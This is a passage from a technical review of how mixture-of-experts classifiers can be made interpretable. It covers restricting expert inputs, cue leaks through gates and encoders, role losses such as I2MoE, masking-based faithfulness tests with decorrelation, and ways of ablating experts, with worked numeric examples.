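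Restricting an expert's function limits how it can combine its inputs, but whether this excludes a cue depends on how the input represents the cue. Suppose the cue is whether an animal has stripes, and the stripes can fall anywhere. Each pixel is then light as often as it is dark, so a weighted sum of pixels has the same average for striped animals as for plain grey ones. A linear expert can't separate the two groups by that average. But if an earlier layer measures local contrast, the same expert can easily use the stripes.

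An architecture's tendencies are even less certain. Studies disagree about whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or shape, so calling a convolutional expert a "texture expert" is a guess until someone tests it. However, an expert that scores each small patch separately and then only averages the scores cannot use the arrangement of the patches, so its architecture limits its cues as an input restriction would.

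Later training can undo the effects of pretraining. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore a network's reliance on texture, so an expert pretrained on outlines might lose its preference for them once it trains with the rest of the mixture. Freezing the expert's weights prevents this, but an expert pretrained only on outlines has never learned to ignore texture, so its response to textured images is hard to predict.

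### The "what" and "where" experiment

Researchers have given experts different structures since the first mixtures of experts. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto applied an early modular network to two visual tasks, identifying an object ("what") and finding its location ("where"). In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan repeated the tasks with competing experts. On each trial, one of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and a label indicated which task to perform.

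Their mixture had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. All three received the image and the task label, while the gate received only the label. For these images, the "where" task was linearly separable, so the expert without hidden units could learn it. One of the larger experts might still have learned both tasks, or the two larger experts might have learned one each. In the simulations, the expert without hidden units always learned the "where" task and one of the larger experts learned the "what" task.

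Competition probably explains this, because a network without hidden units should learn a linear task quickly and so get ahead of the other networks on it.

The result concerns task allocation, and each task had a label. An ordinary photograph has no label indicating whether to use its outline or its texture. Also, the design limited only the smallest expert, so either of the larger ones could have learned the "where" task too, and the experiment had to establish their roles. The design does guarantee, however, that nothing in the image could change the gate weights, because the gate received only the label.

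Jacobs and Jordan also trained six experts to move a simulated robot arm carrying different payloads. The gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. Mass still determined how the experts divided the work, because each payload had a fixed mass. Different experts took over the light, medium and heavy payloads.

### Trees, straight lines and curves

*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* applies structurally different experts to tabular data. The experts are a shallow decision tree, a linear support vector machine and a quadratic discriminant analysis model, which represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and can draw curved boundaries. All three experts and the linear gate receive the same features, so the design restricts the functions each expert can learn but does not withhold any cue.

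Training repeats three steps. For each training case, the method calculates each expert's share of the probability that the mixture gives to the correct class. It then refits each expert, counting every case in proportion to that expert's share. Finally, a linear regression moves the gate weights towards the shares, so each expert gets more weight on the cases it already predicts well.

The table shows how often each expert had the highest gate weight on five of the 16 datasets. The accuracies are for trees with up to three questions in a row.

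| Dataset | Tree | Linear | Quadratic | Accuracy, mixed types | Accuracy, trees only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary with a kink (synthetic) | 18.5% | 39.6% | 41.9% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Four Gaussian classes (synthetic) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Income in census data | 7.9% | 90.2% | 1.9% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer | 52.5% | 0.1% | 47.4% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Varieties of rice | 42.2% | 23.6% | 34.2% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

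The paper takes these percentages to show the shape of the data, for example that the census data are roughly linear. But a quadratic expert can draw a nearly straight line, so its selection does not show that a boundary is curved. The kinked boundary, for instance, consists of two straight lines, yet the linear expert handled one and the quadratic expert handled most of the other.

The four Gaussian classes raise the same problem. The paper describes the best boundary there as effectively linear because, it says, the classes have about the same spread and orientation, which makes the quadratic boundary straight. However, it also describes the classes as having different orientations, which would make the best boundary curved. The 100 per cent use of the quadratic expert is compatible with either description.

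Low use of an expert is just as ambiguous. The linear expert handled only 0.1 per cent of the breast cancer cases, but a single logistic regression was almost perfect on breast cancer data in the tests by Ismail and colleagues, though those data may have contained different measurements. A linear boundary may therefore suit data that the gate hardly ever sends to the linear expert.

Two features of the evaluation add to the uncertainty. When one expert handled more than 90 per cent of cases, the researchers also trained that expert alone and reported the better of the two accuracies, which favours the mixture. They also used the same initialisation procedure throughout, so their repeated runs mainly show the effect of different training data. The researchers acknowledge that when a gate settles on one expert, they can't yet tell whether this was an accident of training or happened because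 a single type of model was enough.

### Leaks through the gate and the encoder

Even if a designer withholds a cue from every expert, the cue can still affect the answer through the gate, as colour did in the earlier example with oranges. Suppose two experts receive only the outline of an ambiguous animal, and their cat-minus-elephant margins are +3 and −1. The gate receives the whole image. If the animal has cat fur, the gate weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted total is 2.4 − 0.2 = +2.2. If it has elephant skin, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the total is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so the answer changes from cat to elephant.

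When a forbidden cue cannot change any expert's output, its whole effect on a mixture of scores is

Δy = Σᵢ Δgᵢ fᵢ

where Δgᵢ is the change in expert i's gate weight. Since the weights always sum to one, the effect is zero if all the experts agree. Otherwise it is at most the total weight that moves between experts times the largest difference between their outputs. In the example, a weight of 0.7 moves between outputs that differ by 4, so the total changes by 2.8.

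Cues can also mix before they reach the experts. Wu (2025), in *Latent-Gated-MoE*, built a classifier that sorts photographs of leaves into five classes by their angle. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, first turns each photograph into a short list of numbers. Each of five experts receives a different part of the list, while the gate receives all of it. Wu argues that this makes the model easier to interpret, because one can trace an expert's output to a specific part of the list.

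That is true of the code, but each number in it can depend on the whole image. Let o measure outline and t measure texture, and suppose the encoder produces z₁ = o + t and z₂ = o − t. An expert that receives only z₁ still receives both cues. Checking whether z₁ and z₂ are correlated would not reveal this if the two cues vary by the same amount, because their covariance, Var(o) − Var(t), would then be zero. A variational autoencoder's training pushes its codes towards independent normal distributions, but independent numbers can still be mixtures of cues. In Wu's design, the gate would also let every part of the code affect how much weight each expert gets.

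### A separate expert for each brain network

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Mixture of Experts for High-Dimensional Spatio-Temporal Data*, give each expert its own encoder instead of a shared one. Their classifier predicts ADHD from brain scans of 4,458 young people at rest. Each scan records activity in 180 brain regions, which the researchers divide among four experts according to known brain networks: default mode, executive control, salience and sensorimotor. Each expert also includes a small simulated quantum circuit, but the argument about interpretation would be the same for ordinary neural networks.

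The paper claims that this design gives "confound-free attributions by construction". This is true in the narrow sense that changing a region in the salience network cannot change the output of the executive expert. But a confound is usually a correlated variable, and the division does not remove correlations. Of the 5 per cent of region pairs with the strongest functional connections, 62.4 per cent fell within a single expert. That is better than the 43.9 per cent for an arbitrary division and the 24.8 per cent expected by chance, but it leaves more than a third of the strongest connections between experts. An expert can therefore pick up information about regions that it does not receive.

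The gate is another possible leak, because it receives the average activity of all 180 regions. This leak was small in the trained model, where the gate weights stayed at about 0.250 ± 0.003 for everyone. A total shift of 0.006, for example, can pass on at most 0.6 per cent of the largest difference between the experts' outputs. Park and colleagues attribute the even weights to their load-balancing penalty, but the same architecture could still learn to route differently.

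The attributions also measure each region's average effect on the 64 numbers that an expert produces, rather than its effect on the diagnosis. A later classifier turns the experts' combined output into a prediction. Suppose a region raises one of an expert's numbers by 1, lowers another by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average effect is zero, but if the later classifier gives those two numbers weights of +1 and −1, the region changes the classifier's score by 2, before multiplying by the gate weight. A region with an attribution of zero may therefore strongly affect the prediction, and the sign of an attribution need not show whether a region counts towards ADHD.

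Park and colleagues cite as evidence of specialisation that each expert gives its largest weights to its own brain network. This was inevitable, since each expert receives no other regions. A better test is whether the division by function helps prediction. The model had an AUC of 0.563 with this division and 0.558 with the arbitrary one, where guessing gives 0.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. An ordinary transformer that received all the regions together reached 0.600. Two ordinary mixtures with the same division by function scored 0.569 and 0.587, so dividing the input may have reduced accuracy somewhat, although the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

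### Experts for text, voice and face

Modalities are easier to separate than brain regions or parts of an image because they arrive as separate data. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) trained one expert on each of text, voice and face, one on each pair, and one on all three. The features came from separate pretrained encoders, and the experts were ensembles of decision trees. On MELD, a collection of filmed conversations, the task was to assign each utterance to one of seven emotions.

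An expert may still receive some of the information in a modality it isn't given. The voice expert receives no transcript, but the recording contains the same words, so the voice features may reflect what the speaker said as well as the tone.

The gate is unusual in that it uses explanations to set the weights. For each input, the method calculates SHAP attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to an expert's output. It reduces their absolute values to one score aₑ per expert and gives expert e the weight

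wₑ = exp(aₑ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ)

where a larger τ makes the weights more equal. The idea is that an expert with larger attributions has more evidence about the input.

The result depended almost entirely on whether the score was the mean or the sum of the attributions. The text expert had 768 features and the expert for all three modalities had 2,048. If the average attribution were 0.005 in both, their mean scores would be equal, but their sums would be 3.84 and 10.24. With τ = 1.5, the value chosen in one experiment, the larger expert would get about 71 times as much weight only because it has more features.

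With means, the trained mixture gave all seven experts almost equal weights, while with sums it gave the expert for all three modalities the highest weight on every test utterance. Neither version chose experts according to the utterance to any useful degree, as Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar acknowledge. Knowing that the expert for all three modalities ranks highest also explains little, because that expert can use any of them.

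The accuracy results are more informative about the cues. The table gives weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven emotions, with more weight on common emotions.

| Model | Weighted F1 on MELD |
| --- | --- |
| Text expert alone | 0.594 |
| Expert for all three modalities alone | 0.602 |
| Three single-modality experts, equal weights | 0.460 |
| Three single-modality experts, weights from sums | 0.574 |
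| All seven experts, weights from means | 0.571 |
| All seven experts, weights from sums | 0.598 |

The text expert did nearly as well as any combination, and a test on individual predictions found no significant difference between it and the best multimodal models. The researchers conclude that text dominates in their version of the task. The gate weights could not have shown this, because the gate gave the text expert either about a seventh of the weight or very little.

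### Restricted gates, separate encoders and fixed weights

Restricting the gate's input as well, as Jacobs and Jordan did, is one way to stop a cue withheld from an expert from affecting that expert's contribution through the gate. If every expert must ignore texture, it is enough to withhold texture from the gate too. The problem is harder when one expert should use only outline and another only texture, because either cue, if the gate receives it, can affect how much weight the other cue's expert gets. To keep the two contributions separate, the gate must receive neither cue.

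Alternatively, each expert could have its own gate that receives only that expert's input. The output is then

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) fᵢ(xᵢ)

and changing one expert's input affects only that expert's contribution. This no longer works if a softmax makes the weights sum to one, because raising one weight then lowers the others. The attribution gate has this flaw: a change in the voice can reduce the text expert's weight. Without the softmax, the contributions stay separate, but the model loses interactions between cues. It cannot learn, for example, that a cheerful sentence means something different in a sarcastic voice, since that requires the voice to change the effect of the words.

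Separate encoders prevent cues from mixing before they reach the experts. For images, the designer must separate the cues before any learned layer, for instance by giving one encoder silhouettes and another small patches of texture. This means training several encoders, which cannot share what they learn. Separate experts can also miss interactions between cues, even when their encoders are good. On MELD, adding an expert for all three modalities to the three single-modality experts raised the weighted F1 from 0.574 to 0.601. But with that expert, the design no longer limits every expert to one cue.

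With fixed weights, no information can leak through the gate. If the experts have separate inputs and the model adds their class scores with constant weights cᵢ, then changing the input of expert j changes the total by exactly cⱼ Δfⱼ. However, fixed weights can perform much worse. On MELD, three single-modality experts with equal weights scored 14 points below a single model that received all three modalities. On CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos with three sentiment classes, the gap was 8 points.

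Most of that drop in score probably comes from making the weights equal, rather than from fixing them. A mixture that gives text a weight of 1 and the other modalities 0 also has fixed weights, and it scores 0.594 on MELD, less than 0.01 below the model with all three modalities. On CMU-MOSEI it scores 0.640, compared with 0.649 for the model with all three. Constant weights chosen on validation data should therefore do at least about as well as the text expert.

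None of these restrictions makes an expert use the cue it receives. An expert limited to outlines can meet all of them and still give the same output for every outline, so some designers also assign roles through the training loss.

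## Assigning roles to experts during training

Another way to give experts different roles is to show each one the whole input and add terms to the training loss that reward it for depending on some parts of the input and not on others. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a design for multimodal classifiers. Its experts are named after kinds of information, such as "unique to the image" and "synergy".

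### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The names come from partial information decomposition, a theory that divides the information two modalities X₁ and X₂ give about a class T into four parts:

I(T; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either modality can supply alone. U₁ is information that only the first modality supplies, and U₂ is information that only the second supplies. S is synergy, which is available only when both modalities are known. Suppose each modality is a single digit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two digits are always equal and the class is that digit, the modalities have one bit of redundancy. If the digits are independent and the class is whether they differ (the XOR rule), the modalities have one bit of synergy, because neither digit alone helps predict the class but together they determine it.

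In an example from Xin and colleagues, a blurry figure on a film's poster and the word "sorcerer" in its plot summary both suggest fantasy, so this information is redundant. Only the poster suggests horror. Recognising the film as a drama requires combining the clothes and faces on the poster with the story.

An ordinary classifier can do well on one kind of information and badly on another. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a 2026 survey, describes a sarcasm detector that scored about 89 per cent F1 when the modalities were redundant and about 24 per cent when the sarcasm appeared only in their combination. To address this problem, an earlier design sorted the training examples by type and trained one expert on each type. Xin and colleagues instead train all the experts together and use the loss to separate their roles.

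### Role losses on noisy inputs

For n modalities, the model has n + 2 experts: one for the information unique to each modality, one for syngergy and one for redundancy. Each expert receives an encoded version of every modality and outputs class scores. The gate also receives every modality and weights the experts' scores, which the model sums as a dense mixture.

During training, each expert processes the intact input and then one altered version for each modality, in which random noise replaces that modality's encoding. Let y be the expert's output for the intact input and y₋ⱼ its output when noise replaces modality j.

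| Expert | Desired behaviour | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique to modality i | Changes when noise replaces i, but not when it replaces another modality | max(0, d(y, y₋ⱼ) − d(y, y₋ᵢ) + m), averaged over the other modalities j |
| Synergy | Changes when noise replaces any modality | cos(y, y₋ⱼ), averaged over all j |
| Redundancy | Stays the same when noise replaces any one modality | 1 − cos(y, y₋ⱼ), averaged over all j |

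Here d is a distance, m is a required margin, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the text expert scores comedy and drama at (2, −1). It outputs (1.8, −1.1) when noise replaces the poster, and (−1, 1) when noise replaces the plot. The distances from the original output are 0.2 and 3.6, so with a margin of 1 the loss is zero. If the expert had relied on the poster, the distances would be swapped and the loss would be 4.4.

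The total loss is the usual classification loss for the whole mixture plus a constant times the average role loss. When the task was to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from four modalities, accuracy was 65.1 per cent with the role losses and 58.7 per cent without them. On ENRICO, a collection of 1,460 mobile app screens in 20 categories, the role losses made little difference (48.2 against 47.6 per cent).

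### The case for the resulting explanations

Because every expert outputs class scores, Xin and colleagues can show what each one added to a prediction. For one animated film, the image and redundancy experts had positive scores for "animation", while the synergy expert had a negative one. The gate gave more weight to the first two, so the total was positive. This fits the poster, which shows cartoon characters.

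They also describe whole datasets by the distribution of gate weights. On ENRICO, for example, the experts for the screenshot dominated, while on hospital records the weights varied strongly between patients. *IMEX-FND* (2026), a fake-news classifier with similar role losses, likewise treats its gate weights as an attribution. Unlike the breakdown for the animated film, these weights do not include the experts' outputs.

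Finally, 15 people each judged whether the expert weights for 20 films made sense. Of the 300 ratings, 70.4 per cent were positive and about 10 per cent negative. The ratings are evidence of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. The participants could judge whether a cartoon poster should matter for "animation", but not whether the image expert had used it.

### What an expert can do and still satisfy its role loss

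None of the role losses in the table uses the correct class. Xin and colleagues connect their method to information decomposition in an appendix, but the losses there compare each expert's answer with the correct one. The role losses in their full training objective only compare an expert's outputs with each other. They reward a pattern of dependence on the modalities, which can differ from the kind of information the expert is named after.

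The text expert can meet its objective by ignoring the poster and responding to the word "sorcerer", even though that information is redundant because the poster also suggests fantasy. "Unique" therefore means only that the expert depends on one modality. The redundancy expert can reduce its loss to zero without using any information, by giving the same answer for every film. The synergy expert can meet its objective without combining the modalities on real films. It can use only the plot, as long as it also detects noise in either modality and reverses its scores when it finds any.

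The gate can also perform the function of the synergy expert. Consider the XOR task, where a positive score means that the two digits differ. The text and image experts each output +1 if their own digit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the redundancy expert always outputs −1.

| Text digit | Image digit | Text expert | Image expert | Redundancy expert | Gate selects | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
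| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Any of the three | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Text expert | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Image expert | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Redundancy expert | −1 |

Every answer is correct, although none of these experts combines the modalities and the synergy expert has no weight. The gate combines the modalities instead, because it receives both digits. These examples are constructed, and a trained model may behave better, but a low role loss does not rule out this behaviour.

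### Measuring faithfulness by masking

In 2026, a group at the University of Alberta began testing explanations from such models by masking parts of the input. The original model compresses each modality into a single vector. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026), the group kept the words and image patches separate so that they could mask each one. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026), they then asked whether assigning roles to experts makes the explanations more faithful.

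Their explanation ranks the features (words or patches) within each modality by importance for the predicted class t. The ranking uses the model's attention and gradients. If s(x) is the model's score for class t, the two measures of faithfulness are

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the top K per cent)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the top K per cent)

The test replaces whatever it removes with an average feature vector. If the ranking is right, removing the top features should lower the score a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should lower it little (low sufficiency). The researchers average both measures over K = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

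Removing any features may lower the score, so they repeat the test with randomly chosen features. On ENRICO, the model with role losses lost 19.01 points when they removed the top features and 5.80 when they removed random ones. The difference, 13.21, is the comprehensiveness gap. For sufficiency, they subtract the top-feature result from the random-feature result, so that a larger gap is better for both measures.

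### Decorrelating the experts

Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different roles may still learn much the same representation, which would make the roles nominal. They therefore added a decorrelation loss, which penalises similarity between experts, and tried three versions of it. The version in their main comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). If Zᵢ holds expert i's internal vectors for a batch of inputs, one input per row, with the average of each column subtracted, then

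CKA(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = ‖Zᵢᵀ Zⱼ‖² / (‖Zᵢᵀ Zᵢ‖ ‖Zⱼᵀ Zⱼ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For experts that produce one number per input, this is the squared correlation. If one expert outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 for four inputs and another outputs 2, 2, −2, −2, their CKA is 1. If the second outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 instead, it is 0. The decorrelation loss is the average CKA over all pairs of experts. It has no information about which expert should use which modality.

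Training with and without each of the two losses gave four models on ENRICO:

| Training | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither loss | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Role losses only | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Decorrelation only | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Both losses | 29.05 | 16.17 |

Role losses alone reduced both gaps, while decorrelation alone slightly increased one and reduced the other. Only the model with both did better on both measures than the model with neither. Its improvement was much larger than the sum of the separate effects, which would give a comprehensiveness gap of 14.29. The micro-averaged F1 score stayed between 52 and 53 per cent in all four models. Kim and colleagues conclude that roles alone do not guarantee faithful explanations, and that roles work best when the experts' representations are also separate.

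The researchers also tested decorrelation on MIMIC-IV, where the model predicts death from hospital records, and on MMIMDb, where it predicts a film's genres from its poster and plot. Both models in each row below have role losses, and the figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness gap, without → with decorrelation | Sufficiency gap, without → with decorrelation |
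| --- | --- | --- |
| ENRICO | 13.2 ± 2.9 → 29.1 ± 11.4 | 8.8 ± 2.5 → 16.2 ± 10.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | 3.3 ± 1.4 → 8.8 ± 3.0 | 3.8 ± 2.2 → 8.4 ± 3.3 |
| MMIMDb | 20.4 ± 2.6 → 24.7 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 2.7 → 26.5 ± 0.8 |

The other two decorrelation losses also increased both gaps on all three datasets. All 18 comparisons therefore showed an improvement, although they share the same baseline runs.

### How far the masking results can be trusted

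The consistency across datasets is the best evidence that decorrelation raises these scores. The size of the effect is much less certain. With three runs and a standard deviation of 11.44, a standard 95 per cent interval for the largest ENRICO gap is about 1 to 57. For sufficiency, the model with both losses was only 2.67 points ahead of the model with neither, and its standard deviation was 10.44. The four-way comparison gives no spreads for the gaps, so the drop from role losses alone could also be chance.

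The choice of settings also favoured decorrelation. For each version of the loss, the researchers tried 18 strengths, discarded those that reduced validation performance by more than two percentage points, and chose the one with the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data. The baseline had only one setting. Using separate test data does not remove this advantage, because a training run that happened to produce a large gap on validation data will probably also produce one on test data. Suppose all 18 strengths were equally good and each three-run average varied by 6.6 points, as the spread of the selected ENRICO model implies. The best of the 18 would then be about 12 points above their mean, compared with a reported gain of 16. With the baseline's smaller spread, the advantage would be about 3 points. New training runs at the chosen strength would show how much of the gain was luck.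 The sufficiency gaps are somewhat better evidence, since the researchers did not select for them directly.

Masked inputs are also unusual, which can badly distort the scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognise masked movie reviews and changed the classifier's confidence only on those. Comprehensiveness for one kind of explanation rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although predictions on the original reviews stayed the same and the explanations did not improve. Even randomly chosen explanations reached 0.65.

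Nobody built such a detector into the mixtures, but role losses train experts on damaged inputs and reward the synergy expert for changing its output when a modality is missing. This training could therefore affect how the model responds to masking without affecting how it classifies intact inputs. Subtracting the random baseline removes any general reaction to missing features, but not a reaction that depends on which features are missing.

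A larger gap can also come from a difference between the models rather than a better explanation. Suppose two models each have 100 features and lose 60 points if all of them are removed. The first depends on two features worth 30 points each, the second on 40 features worth 1.5 points each, and each model's explanation ranks its features perfectly. Removing the top five features costs the first model 60 points and the second 7.5, while removing five random features costs each of them 3 on average. The gaps are therefore 57 and 4.5, although both explanations are equally faithful. In their earlier study, Kim and colleagues found larger drops in their mixture than in an ordinary transformer and interpreted this as stronger faithfulness. They also suggested that the mixture concentrates importance in fewer features, which could by itself produce the larger drops. By these formulas, doubling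 all the class scores would also double the gap without changing any prediction.

It is also unclear whether less overlap between experts caused the improvement. On MIMIC-IV, one of the other decorrelation losses reduced the overlap (average CKA) by 0.31 and raised the comprehensiveness gap by 2.0 points, while the CKA loss reduced the overlap by only 0.13 but raised the gap by 5.5 points. On MMIMDb, the same two losses reduced the overlap by 0.15 and 0.03 respectively, but raised the gap by almost the same amount. Kim and colleagues accept that separation does not fully determine faithfulness.

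High scores do not require assigned roles either. In a sparse mixture without them, decorrelation raised the comprehensiveness gap on ENRICO from 20.24 to 28.97 and the sufficiency gap from 19.71 to 27.01. This model matched the best role-based mixture on comprehensiveness and scored well above it on sufficiency. It has a different architecture and gate, which may explain why decorrelation without roles worked better here than in the four-way comparison.

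### A test with known answers

To check the roles more directly, Kim and colleagues used synthetic datasets from *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024). Each dataset contains one known kind of information: unique to the first modality, unique to the second, redundant, or synergistic through XOR. They trained a separate model on each dataset and recorded the average gate weight of the expert named for that kind of information. Equal weighting would give each of the four experts 25 per cent.

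| Information in the data | Weight on the matching expert, role losses only | With decorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique to the first modality | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Unique to the second modality | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Synergy | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Redundancy | 26.2% | 39.6% |

With role losses alone, the synergy expert received less than an equal share of the weight on data that contained only synergy. Decorrelation helped in all four cases, but other experts still received 58 to 73 per cent of the weight. The decorrelation loss was also stronger in this test, at 3 to 10, than on the three real datasets, where it was 0.2 or less. The experts in the models trained on those datasets may therefore match their names less well than this test suggests.

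"Correct" is hard to define in this test. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, a 2023 paper on measuring these kinds of information, treats them as properties of the data that exist before anyone trains a model, but a model may use the data differently. Wenderoth and colleagues point out that when information is redundant, a network can use one modality or all of them. The network they trained on redundant data owed about 39 per cent of its behaviour to interactions between modalities, although either modality would have been enough. So giving weight to the text expert on redundant data is not necessarily a mistake, but it does mean that the weight on the "redundancy" expert is a poor measure of how much redundancy a dataset contains.

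There is less freedom for synergy, because an accurate model must combine the modalities somewhere. A synergy expert with 27 per cent of the weight may still contribute most of the answer if its scores are large. If it doesn't, other experts or the gate must be combining the modalities, as in the XOR example. The gate weights can't show which of these is happening.

### Testing whether an expert does its named job

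The masking results can't show it either, because Kim and colleagues merged the experts' importance maps into one ranking before masking any features. Their measures test whether the features ranked highly matter to the whole model. One could run the same test on a network with no experts, and a perfect score would be compatible with any assignment of names to experts. A faithful ranking may show that the word "piano" mattered to the prediction without showing that the text expert used it.

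Testing whether the experts' names fit requires looking at each expert's own output. For a uniqueness expert, one can replace the poster with one from another film and check that the expert's scores hardly change, then do the same with the plot. Experts may have learned to recognise noise, and using real posters avoids this problem. It also tests whether the role holds on inputs like those the model will classify.

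The earlier test with two outlines and two textures can be adapted for the synergy expert by using two posters and two plots. Suppose the expert's score for "drama" rises by 2 with either poster when the second plot replaces the first. The expert is then adding separate evidence from the two modalities, and its name is wrong for these films. If the score instead rises by 3 with one poster and falls by 1 with the other, the effect of the plot depends on the poster, which is what "synergy" should mean.

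Kim and colleagues calculated a similar quantity for pairs of words and image patches in their earlier study. In the synergy expert, pairs of more important features interacted more strongly. They measured this interaction only in that expert, so it is unknown whether the text and image experts combine the modalities just as much.

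## Removing an expert from a trained classifier

The obvious way to find out whether an expert changed a prediction is to remove the expert, run the same image again and compare the predictions. This is called ablation. The experimenter must decide what replaces the expert's output and what happens to its gate weight, and these choices can change the result even in a mixture of three experts. Most published experiments used language models, but one early study used image classifiers.

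### What replaces the output

The simplest way to remove an expert is to replace its output with zero. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, shape expert A contributes +0.64 to a total cat-minus-elephant margin of +0.80, so removing it this way leaves a margin of +0.16.

Another option is to replace the expert's output with its mean over many images. This keeps the expert's general tendency and removes only what it adds about this image. On the four test images that combined two outlines with two textures, A's margins were +4, +2, −2 and −4. Their mean is 0, so replacing A's output with the mean gives the same result as replacing it with zero. In a dataset with more cats than elephants, A's mean margin might be +1, and replacing its output with the mean would leave 0.16 + 0.32 = +0.48.

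One can also replace the expert's output with its output for a different image. If that image shows an ordinary elephant, A's margin is −4, the total is 0.16 − 1.28 = −1.12, and the answer changes to "elephant". This measures the effect of wrong information, which can be much larger than the effect of missing information.

In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of replacing the same set of experts in language models. With half the experts removed, replacing each with a simple linear function of its input gave an accuracy 3.45 percentage points higher in OLMoE, and 1.37 points higher in Moonlight, than replacing it with its mean output. How necessary an expert seems can also depend on the task. With a quarter of the experts replaced by their means, models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their original accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5 to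 65 per cent on school mathematics problems.

### What happens to the gate weights

After removing an expert, one can leave the other gate weights unchanged or renormalise them to sum to one. The table shows both options for the cat example, with all experts active and the removed expert's output replaced by zero.

| Experts removed | Total with weights kept | Total with weights renormalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
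| None | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Shape expert A | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Shape expert B | +0.24 | +0.33 |
| Texture expert | +1.20 | +2.00 |
| A and B | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Renormalising divides the total by the sum of the remaining weights, so in this mixture it changes the size of the margin but never its sign.

Top-k routing adds a third option, re-routing, in which the gate chooses a substitute for the removed expert. With k = 2, the gate selects the texture expert and A, with weights of 0.56 and 0.44, and the total is +0.33. If nothing replaces A and the texture expert keeps its weight, the total is −0.56 and the answer is "elephant". If B replaces A, the total is +0.24 and the answer remains "cat". The original answer therefore depended on A, given the experts the gate had selected, but the model could have reached the same answer with B in A's place.

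Inside a deep network, how the weights are handled can matter more than which experts are removed. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the less active half of the experts in every layer of several language models. They handled the weights in four ways and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

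| Model | Intact | Keep | Renormalise | Re-route, training rule | Re-route, original probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74 | 44 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

Which option is worst depends on how the model computed its weights during training. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the gate's original probabilities for the selected experts, which sum to less than one. Suppose they sum to 0.3 and half of that belongs to disabled experts. Renormalising raises the remaining sum from 0.15 to 1, which multiplies every surviving contribution by 6.7. The layer adds these contributions to a running total from earlier layers, so they become far too large relative to that total. Granite and Qwen3 rescale the selected weights to sum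 to one, so using the original probabilities makes their experts' contributions too small.

The collapse of DeepSeek-V2-Lite is weak evidence about the disabled experts, because the model has a perplexity of only 17.2 without them if the routing weights are left unchanged. Ali and colleagues likewise found that, with half the experts removed, re-routing worked best in all four of their models when it followed the weighting rule used in training. The image networks of Pavlitska and colleagues rescale the selected weights to sum to one, so renormalising or re-routing with the usual rescaling would follow their training rule. But following the rule doesn't always minimise the damage. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that renormalising lowered the accuracy of a version of Qwen3-30B that had learned to skip experts.

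In a network with several expert layers, removing an expert also changes the input to later gates. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* swaps selected experts for inactive ones at three layers and normally allows routing in the other layers to change, so the measured effect includes the effect of any rerouting. Keeping the routing in those layers fixed would exclude it.

### Redundant experts and Shapley values

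The cat example also shows how redundancy can hide an expert's importance. Removing either A or B from the full classifier leaves the answer at "cat", but removing both changes it to "elephant". Someone who removed one expert at a time would conclude that neither shape expert mattered. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) therefore deactivates all the experts it has linked to a question at once, an average of about 20 in one language model and 17 in another, and compares the result with deactivating a random set of the same size.

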